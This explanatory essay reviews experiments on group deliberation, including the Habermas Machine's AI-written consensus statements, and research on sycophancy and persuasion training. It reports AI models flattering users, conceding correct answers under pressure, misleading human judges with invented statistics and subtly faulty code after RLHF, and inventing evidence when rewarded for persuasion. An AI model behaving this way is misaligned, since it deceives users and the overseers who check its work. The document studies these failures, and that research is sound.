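Deliberative polls don't show how learning would change if the groups also had to agree on something. *Deliberation and Civic Virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne 2008) describes an experiment in Finland that tested this more directly. In November 2006, 135 people from the Turku region spent a day considering whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant.

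The participants began with a quiz of 15 multiple-choice questions, ten on energy and five on politics in general. They read briefing material and questioned a panel of two supporters and two opponents of nuclear power. Then they split at random into 12 groups of 10 to 13 people, which talked for three hours with a moderator who intervened only when necessary, for example if someone dominated. Six groups ended with a secret ballot, and the other six wrote a common statement. The organisers then collected the briefing material, and everyone took the quiz again.

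The groups that wrote a statement looked for facts and points of view that all their members could accept as relevant, without having to agree about the power plant. This is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus. The researchers expected this approach to make people justify their views more thoroughly, but also saw a risk of group pressure.

These are the average numbers of correct answers:

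| Type of question | Secret ballot: before | Secret ballot: after | Common statement: before | Common statement: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, answer in the briefing (6 questions) | 2.88 | 3.99 | 2.84 | 4.22 |
| Energy, answer not in the briefing (4 questions) | 2.03 | 2.27 | 2.09 | 2.63 |
| General politics (5 questions) | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.76 |

Across the ten energy questions, people in the ballot groups gained 1.35 correct answers and people in the statement groups gained 1.92. Scores on general politics hardly changed, which suggests that taking the quiz twice did not by itself improve scores.

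On the four questions that the briefing didn't answer, only people in the statement groups clearly improved, by about half a question on average, although both kinds of group had heard the same experts. They seem to have learned something from talking to one another that they had not read. But the difference between the two kinds of group is only 0.3 of a question, and Grönlund and colleagues tested the gains within each kind of group, not that difference. With six groups of each kind, a few well-informed members or one good moderator could have affected the result.

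Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010), in *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, also conclude that knowledge increased more in the statement groups, which produced a shared text. They found no systematic difference between these groups and the others in how opinions changed or in signs of social pressure. People whose initial opinion was in the majority in their group gained about as much energy knowledge as everyone else.

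This is some of the best evidence that a group can work towards a shared text without losing accuracy, but the task was unusually favourable. The participants had balanced information and could say openly that they disagreed about the plant. Groups that had to answer yes or no together might have put more pressure on their members. The quiz also tested what individuals knew, not whether the statements were accurate, and a group may leave out of its text a fact that its members know.

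We don't know why the statement groups learned more. Writing may have kept people on the subject for longer than a ballot did, or they may have had to check what they meant before they could put it in a sentence that everyone accepted. In either case, the benefit would come from writing the statement themselves, and they might lose it if a machine mediator wrote the statement for them.

### People who only read the statement

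A group statement can also inform people who did not take part in the discussion. In Korsholm, a Finnish municipality, a citizens' jury wrote a statement before a referendum on a merger. Researchers gave the statement to one set of voters and compared them with voters who did not receive it. The readers knew more about the merger, had more trust and were better able to see it from other people's points of view. The University of Turku's *An increase in knowledge changed voting intentions in the referendum* reports that only the increase in knowledge was associated with a change in how they intended to vote. The researchers controlled who received the statement but not who learned from it, so other differences between readers might explain that association.

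The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* summarises a later field experiment on forest policy, which also found that reading a jury's statement made people better informed. Both results make the statement's accuracy more important, because readers could come to share any mistake in it.

### Software as the moderator

Deliberative polls are expensive to run in person, and Fishkin and colleagues hope to use new technology to extend them to far more people. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that more than 900 Americans discussed climate and energy in a web-based event in 2021. The Finnish team repeated its nuclear power experiment online, with broadly similar results. On Stanford University's online platform, an automated moderator replaces the human one in small groups. It manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet members to talk and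 keeps the group to its agenda.

Such a moderator facilitates the discussion, like the AI facilitators in the hidden-profile experiments. It doesn't write a group statement, so nothing rewards it for getting people to agree.

An AI-moderated poll that compares participants' knowledge only with that of a control group at home would show whether the whole event had taught people anything, but the gain might come entirely from the briefing. To find out what the moderator adds, organisers would need to give everyone the same materials and then randomly assign them to groups moderated by the software, groups with a human moderator, or no group. Software makes this much cheaper because it can run hundreds of small groups at once. With that many groups, one knowledgeable member or unusually good discussion would have little effect on the averages.

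## Experiments on group statements written by AI

In the Finnish experiment on nuclear power, people wrote their common statements themselves, whereas Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes them for the group. Its developers tested it on thousands of people in the United Kingdom, who tended to like its drafts and to agree with one another more after reading them. The developers did not report testing whether the drafts were true.

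### From the 2022 system to the Habermas Machine

The machine grew out of a system that Bakker and colleagues built in 2022. That system used a reward model to predict how much each group member would agree with each of 16 candidate statements. More than 70% of the time, people preferred its statements to those of language models that were only prompted. Much of its success came from the final ranking of the candidates, since it also did significantly better than a similarly trained version without that step.

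In another test, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input. Those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement. A mediator can therefore lose approval by leaving things out, which gives some protection against this source of inaccuracy. But these members' entire opinions were missing, and they might not have noticed the loss of a single fact, particularly one that someone else had contributed.

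Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the basic design, changed how the system combines its predictions and let members criticise the draft. The process takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A large language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
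3. A much smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to give members several winners to compare.
5. Members rate and rank these statements, and a real election picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements, which members also rate and rank.
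8. Members choose between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

The members never talk to each other, so the machine resembles a mediator who meets each party to a dispute separately and then proposes a text.

### What earned a reward

The two models learned from different judgments. The large model learned to imitate statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. The reward model learned mainly from participants' rankings of statements by how much they agreed with them. It also learned to predict whether participants would rate a statement's argument highly, regardless of their own opinion. The reward was therefore predicted agreement, with some weight on how good the argument seemed.

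Choosing from 16 drafts is fairly weak optimisation, and Tessler and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the large model towards ever higher predicted approval. This selection may not be strong enough to make approval and accuracy conflict, so good results here would not show that stronger optimisation is safe.

The simulated election also differs from a bridging score. It uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. A statement that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote wins, and near-identical candidates don't split the vote. Suppose three members of a group support a policy and two oppose it:

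| Draft | Three supporters rank it | Two opponents rank it |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the supporters | 1st | 3rd |
| Compromise | 2nd | 2nd |
| Sides with the opponents | 3rd | 1st |

The first draft beats each of the others by three votes to two and wins, although two of the five members like it least. Choosing the draft by the lower of the two groups' approval rates would probably select the compromise instead. So the election alone would not stop three members from adopting a falsehood that makes their side look good. In practice the large model may rarely write such a one-sided draft, and the other two members can object in their critiques.

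In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) explain the reason for using rankings. The earlier formula assumed that the strength of one person's preference could be weighed directly against another's, so people could gain influence by exaggerating how much they liked or disliked a statement.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random as the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that their group preferred to the machine's. For every question, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator, with no round of critiques.

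Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for agreement and 1.54 times for quality. This is a clear but modest advantage over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but the advantage in agreement remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

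A group of 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view and less influenced by the writer's own opinion. They saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The informativeness rating comes closest to measuring accuracy, but it records raters' impressions. "Reoffending falls by 40% after community sentences" seems more informative than "community sentences may reduce reoffending", even if somebody made up the figure.

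Critiques made the statements more popular. Across three experiments with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever came after they had put in some effort, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Members ranked the statements that used critiques higher than those that didn't, which suggests that the content of the critiques mattered.

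Critiques also give members their best chance to correct mistakes, but members may object to a figure because it is wrong or because it helps the other side. To find out whether revision improves accuracy, researchers would have to sort the critiques by reason and check how the text changed after each kind.

### How far groups moved

Before and after the discussions, participants said how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a unanimous one scores 100.

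The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five without neutral members, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one extra person changing sides in every five groups. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of a group statement, and their groups did not converge. This makes it unlikely that people changed their minds just because they learned what others thought. But the effect may not require an AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged after reading statements by human mediators, at least in the rounds where members preferred the human's statement.

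The initial majority grew somewhat more often (in 29 to 32% of rounds) than the initial minority (20 to 26%). Whether this made people better informed depends on how often the majorities were right about the factual premises. Unlike the Delphi experiments, this one can't show that, because most of its questions asked what the country should do.

The machine's wording also seems to have influenced participants strongly. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. If the statement contained a mistake, they might then repeat it as their own belief.

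### What happened to minority views

A system built to win agreement might ignore whoever is outnumbered. The researchers tested for this using software that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "yes" and those for a plain "no", then located every opinion and group statement along it.

People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36%, slightly more than their share, in the revised statements that followed their critiques. Almost all the statements (96%) fell between the group's most opposed opinions.

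The method is rough, since an opinion's place on the line correlated at only 0.64 with the position its writer had reported. It also measures only a statement's stance, not its contents. For example, one group's draft on speed limits in the 2022 study left out road deaths. A revision that recommended a trial of lower limits would move towards the view of the member who had raised them, but could still fail to mention them.

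### A citizens' assembly without the experts

Most of these participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a harder test, the researchers recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK population through the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. These participants discussed nine questions in small groups over three one-hour online sessions in April and May 2023. The machine's statements were about as popular as before, and agreement rose again.

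Because every group had the same questions, the researchers could look for shifts across the whole assembly. They found some evidence of a shift towards five positions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage more national pride | 42% | 57% |
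| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions by 2050 | 75% | 80% |

Views on rejoining the European Union did not change. The analysis was exploratory, and the evidence is weaker for the last three positions than for the first two.

The result on prisons resembles that of the first British deliberative poll, but the virtual assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and the article reports no knowledge quiz. The assembly's members may have reached the same conclusion by sharing what they already knew, or by following statements that sounded reasonable.

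Tessler and colleagues checked whether the model had steered people. Groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" were not significantly more likely to move in that direction, which the researchers take as evidence against political bias in the model. But their test relies on differences between groups, and the same model wrote for every group. If it tended to add the same one-sided fact about prisons each time, all the groups could shift together, and comparing them might not reveal the effect.

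### No test of the facts

The article reports no test of whether the statements were accurate or whether participants became better informed. Tessler and colleagues write that the machine cannot check facts and that, if people's opinions are ill-informed, it "may generate an ill-informed or harmful output". As they point out, other democratic processes have the same weakness, but an ordinary citizens' assembly brings in experts partly to reduce it. They also accept that real uses of the machine would need a larger process around it.

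The AI can also introduce mistakes. In one published example, a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement proposed that the government invest in voluntary ways of raising turnout, which no member had suggested. This may be a good compromise, but it depends on the assumption that such measures work, and no member had offered evidence that they do.

When Dong and colleagues reanalysed the assembly's data, they had to cut extra text from 29 of the statements. In a statement about prisons, the extra text said that the group had "worked really well together" and that the tool had helped people overcome their fear of working in groups. Members of these groups never spoke to one another, so the model may have invented this. Dong and colleagues describe the text only as misidentified content, and don't say whether participants saw it.

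The direct way to test for shared error is to give group members a false belief and see whether the statement repeats it. No published experiment appears to have done this with a machine mediator. Researchers could, for example, give participants a short briefing with a wrong figure for the cost of a prison place. In some groups only the supporters of prison would get the wrong figure, and in others everyone would. The researchers would then count how often the wrong figure appeared in the first drafts, the election winners and the revisions. Some groups would need a correct but equally unfamiliar figure, since a model that left out all figures would otherwise seem good at removing false ones.

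A cheaper study could start now, because the developers have published the data, including the winning and losing statements that members ranked and each member's rating of them. Fact-checkers could score a sample of these statements to get a first estimate of the correlation between approval and accuracy, although the sample would exclude candidate statements that the simulated elections eliminated before members saw them.

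### Do such systems win by being vague?

Critics often suspect that a machine can please everyone only by saying very little. Dong and colleagues tested a version of this suspicion by defining ambiguity as disagreement about what a text would mean in practice. They take a statement and a set of concrete cases, and ask a varied set of people two questions about each case: does the statement permit it, and does the statement prohibit it? Someone who answers "no" to both is undecided and counts as half a vote for permission. If x is the average vote for permission, the ambiguity of the statement for that case is

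4x(1 − x).

Each case's score is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when opinion is evenly split or everyone is undecided. The final score is the average across cases. Suppose a university promises to "maintain a welcoming environment". Everyone thinks this permits a student debate, 80% think it permits an angry protest, and 50% think it permits a speaker who has insulted a religion. The three scores are 0, 0.64 and 1, and their average is about 0.55.

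The experiments required thousands of such judgments, so the researchers mostly used language models instead of real people. One model wrote the cases and invented 30 raters with opposing interests, and another answered for each rater.

The method was applied to four public consultations on Polis, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. If vagueness helped statements win support on both sides, more ambiguous statements should have had higher bridging scores. None of the four showed a stable relationship in that direction. In the energy consultation, more ambiguous statements tended to have slightly lower scores.

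The researchers then analyzed the Habermas Machine's winning statements from the virtual assembly, using only groups that had members on both sides at the start. The more ambiguous a statement was, the fewer members strongly agreed with it. "Slightly agree" and neutral ratings together rose by about as much. Disagreement hardly changed, so ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without persuading opponents.

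This counts against the simplest form of the suspicion, as does the finding that outside raters thought the machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators. But the evidence has several weaknesses. Dong and colleagues compared their simulated raters with real ones only on campus speech rules, where the two rankings of 20 policies had a correlation of 0.48. Some simulated raters were also odd choices, such as a 67-year-old homeowner from Oakland County, Michigan, for the British question about prisons.

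A noisy measure can make a real relationship hard to detect. Suppose true ambiguity had a correlation of 0.3 with the bridging score, and the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.48 with true ambiguity, as they did for campus speech. We would then expect an observed correlation of about 0.3 × 0.48 ≈ 0.14. In a consultation with 100 statements, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from chance, although we would be less likely to miss it in all four consultations.

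The study is also correlational. A deeply divided group may receive a vaguer statement because its members have little in common, and may like it less for the same reason. The analysis covers only winning statements, so it can't show whether a vague draft tends to beat a precise one written for the same group. Comparing winning and losing statements from the same round would answer that question more directly.

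Even a perfect measure of ambiguity would not show whether a statement is accurate. For example, "Foreign aid takes up a quarter of the budget" is precise but false.

The opposite danger is that a draft is too precise. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that language models often choose a single meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. If five people ask for "fair" criminal sentences, a draft that defines fairness as equal treatment for equal crimes misreports anyone who meant that judges should consider an offender's circumstances. A mediator might do better to point out the ambiguity and ask people which meaning they intended.

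### Critics and the developers' replies

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine removes the most important part of deliberation, since members never have to defend their views to each other. If someone writes that a prison place costs £200,000 a year, no other member will ask them where that number came from. Palomo Hernández also disputes naming the machine after Jürgen Habermas, because it makes agreement a requirement. Habermas thought that people in a discussion should be open to agreement but did not have to reach it, and that any outcome should stay open to challenge.

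That last charge is partly right. A ranked election always produces a winner, even if every member dislikes all the candidate statements. The separate agreement ratings would reveal this, but only if the organisers looked at them and were willing to report that the group had not agreed. Tessler and colleagues reply in the original article that a statement can reflect a range of opinions and that members may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In a later essay, they give the example of a statement that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another. This would be close to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus, and probably more accurate than a forced compromise. But the machine will choose such a statement only when it predicts that members will rank it first.

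Other critics focus on how people see the machine. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, warns in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who believe an AI is neutral may examine its statements less critically. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg similarly suggest in a letter to *Science* that the machine's apparent objectivity may have influenced how participants judged it. This matters for accuracy because only the group's members check the statements for errors. An experiment could test this concern by showing people the same statement, containing a mistake, and telling half of them that a person wrote it.

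Sætra also objects that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another, and fears that the result is a "consensus machine". Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement such a system produces and whether it is morally inclusive.

In their essay, Tessler and colleagues concede that people who write to a machine in private miss the chance to build trust and empathy. But they think people may also be franker when the rest of the group isn't watching, and participants said in surveys that they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also confirm that the machine was deliberately designed not to address the quality of the information people brought to it. They now want to add safeguards such as expert evidence, but warn that an AI that supplied the facts could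 lead users to predetermined conclusions.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends limiting AI to finding agreement among positions people have written themselves, as Polis does, rather than having it write the consensus. This would prevent the model from inventing a claim or blurring someone's point in a paraphrase, but it would not remove errors that participants share.

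The developers expect other problems when they move from five people to thousands. In their essay, they warn that optimising for approval in a very large group might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some the model had made up. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more stages.

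Each stage adds a chance of losing a fact. If a fact that only one resident knows has a 50% chance of surviving each of the three stages, it has a 12.5% chance of reaching the final text. But residents could check whether their own table's statement still included the fact, which would be much harder with a single summary of everyone's views.

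## Experiments on models trained to please or persuade people

Researchers have checked accuracy more often in models that talk to one person at a time than in machine mediators. Some researchers trained these one-on-one models to win people's approval or change their minds.

Much of this research is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its audience wants to hear even when it is inaccurate. For example, a sycophantic model might give the correct figure for foreign aid when someone asks neutrally, but agree with a user who writes "I think it's a quarter of the budget". The term doesn't cover agreeing with a user who is right.

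### How ratings can teach a model to agree

Training on a reward model's scores pushes a language model towards whatever raters seem to like, which may include agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that endorse it before this training. If the training is light, then

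change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β is the strength of the training. Sycophancy rises if agreement earns more than correction on average, and falls if it earns less. The starting point matters too. For the same rewards, a model that endorses the false belief half the time will change about 25 times as much as one that endorses it 1% of the time. A model that is already reliable on a question is therefore partly protected.

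The average reward also depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. For example, raters might compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth contains an obvious blunder and they prefer it only 1% of the time. On the scale that reward models use, the tenth answer's deficit is larger than the other nine answers' combined lead, so the correction gets a slightly higher reward than the agreeing answers do on average. Raters who punish blatant errors can therefore prevent some sycophancy even if they usually prefer agreement.

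Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made sycophancy more common. It made sycophancy less common on the rest, where predicted approval was therefore a useful guide to the truth.

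### Two early experiments

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

The researchers then analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's views, but they also preferred truthful answers. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of their choices, though not always the best.

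In another test, the reward model for Claude 2 scored answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose truthful answers less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they were not protecting their pride. Some may have held the same belief, and others may have found the false answer convincing, since they weren't allowed to look anything up.

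Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects the people who judge the answers. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. Human judges had three minutes to check whether an answer was right and ten minutes to check a program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

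| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Meanwhile, the share of correct outputs barely rose. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled the judges far less often, so the original reward caused the problem.

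These models were small by today's standards, and judges with more than three minutes might have caught more errors. But people who vote on a group statement may not spend longer than that either.

### When users liked the wrong model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed the model's memory and training data. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

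OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts, which it now calls the wrong decision. The episode shows that a developer can miss a serious fault while approval is rising, but because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

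Users may not notice the fault in sycophantic advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI advice on conflicts with other people. Participants who received the sycophantic advice became less willing to repair the conflict, yet they rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Only the participants rated the advice, and the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

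### Are ratings really the cause?

Several studies from 2026 complicate the idea that models learn to agree with people simply because people rate agreement highly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. For each of three collections of human preferences, they first took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the percentage in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

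| Source of the preferences | All claims | Invalid moral and interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, where the public compares models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is a clear exception. The differences suggest that results depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values, which is encouraging for cross-group approval, but its raters did not have to agree with anyone on the opposing side.

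*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through each stage of their training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

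Preference training can also pass on sycophancy from other models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models on preference data generated by pairs of "teacher" models. A trained model's sycophancy was strongly correlated with the ratio between its two teachers' rates of sycophancy. A mediator could therefore be sycophantic even if its developers don't reward it for approval.

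An AI judge can create the same problem without any human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. For social harmony, which the designer of a mediator might well ask for, it wrote an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model to favour each value and another to favour its opposite. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often, at an average rate of 39.9% against 36.9%. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the results went in both directions.

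Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, though newer ones have since come out. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models close to zero. Developers can therefore largely remove this kind of sycophancy, at least as this test measures it. On average, models gave in more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than to those who seemed open to it (14%).

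Adding a paragraph about the user just before the question raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A mediator also reads about its audience before it writes, but these experiments described only one user to each model, so they don't show what a model does with descriptions of people who disagree with one another.

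### More persuasive and less accurate

Trying to change people's minds can also make a model less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, scored 466,769 claims from the conversations.

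The claims had an average accuracy of 77 out of 100, and the fact-checker rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. But changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
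| Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

Picking the best of 12 replies is close to what the Habermas Machine does with its 16 drafts, although the reward here was a change of opinion instead of approval. Accuracy fell slightly, as we would expect if persuasiveness and accuracy were slightly negatively correlated among the candidates.

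Supervised fine-tuning is an exception to the general pattern. Models trained to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds became more accurate but not clearly more persuasive. Training on successful examples therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but this result doesn't show that a model can become more persuasive while staying accurate.

The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which increased persuasion by 27% compared with simply asking models to be persuasive. But with this instruction, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

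False claims don't seem to have been more convincing than true ones. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, true or false, and the errors seem to have been a by-product. The researchers estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. A participant would therefore hear about 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7. The experiments did not test whether people were better or worse informed afterwards.

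A mediator that talks to each member at length could overwhelm them with claims in this way, but a 100-word statement is too short to do so.

### Training for persuasion alone

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used stronger optimization. They based their experiment on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence provided. Its reward was essentially

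final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt,

with a small bonus for using the right format.

The sceptical juror began with a 10% belief in guilt. The smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The model also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six. The trained models became worse at recognising invented evidence when asked about it, so some of the inventions may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

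The researchers then tried several remedies. Telling the models which tactics were acceptable and training them on honest examples both reduced bad behaviour at first, but much of this benefit disappeared once the models were rewarded only for persuasion. The researchers also trained the models to detect invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but used forbidden tactics about as often as before. A mediator could likewise be good at spotting false claims and still write them if its reward doesn't depend on leaving them out.

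Changing the reward worked better. The new reward subtracted 0.3 for each of 11 forbidden tactics, such as false information and threats, that appeared in a trial. Over 200 steps of training, the two main models reduced their use of these tactics by 57% and 55%, while their persuasiveness increased by 27% and 26%. When the models first learned from honest examples written by a stronger model, their use of the tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and their persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%. These gains in persuasiveness were smaller than those without the penalty.

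The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, although distortion is the greater concern for accuracy. A single AI model played the juror, counted the forbidden tactics and assigned the penalties, so some of the improvement could come from prosecutors learning to use tactics that this model did not detect. Human jurors might react differently to the same arguments.

### From one person to two opposed groups

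All these experiments reward a model for pleasing or persuading one person at a time. Rewarding a model for approval across groups should reduce the most obvious kind of sycophancy, which is flattering one side.

The advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments could please a user by ignoring the other person in the conflict. The same advice would probably get a low bridging score if the other person also had to approve it.

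Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might reward agreement with a false belief. The rater may share the belief, or may not share it but find a supportive answer kinder. They conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, because that person is more likely to hold the belief behind the prompt. If so, using raters from an opposing group should weaken this effect, except where both groups share the error.

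Persuasive wording is also likely to work across groups, since a fluent argument can mislead people on both sides. In Wen and colleagues' first experiment, training raised the share of wrong answers that judges approved from 41% to 65%. If two groups made such mistakes independently, the share that both approved would rise from 17% to 42%. If each group also approved 80% of correct answers throughout, a correct answer would be 3.8 times as likely as a wrong one to win both groups' approval before training, but only 1.5 times as likely afterwards. Requiring both groups to approve would still be better than relying on one, but training would have removed much of the benefit.

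Omission can also carry over when the missing fact is unwelcome to both sides. For example, if both groups like a compromise and neither wants to think about its cost, a draft that leaves out the cost might please everyone.

### Tests on divided audiences

Two experiments from 2026 tested how people respond to AI-written text from across a political divide. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in political headlines and then check the headlines with a chatbot. The chatbots leaned left or right and searched only news sources with the same leaning. People came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's leaning differed from their own.

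However, people also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion, so they may accept an error even from a source on the other side. The chatbots answered individuals and were not rewarded for satisfying both groups, so this is only indirect evidence about mediators.

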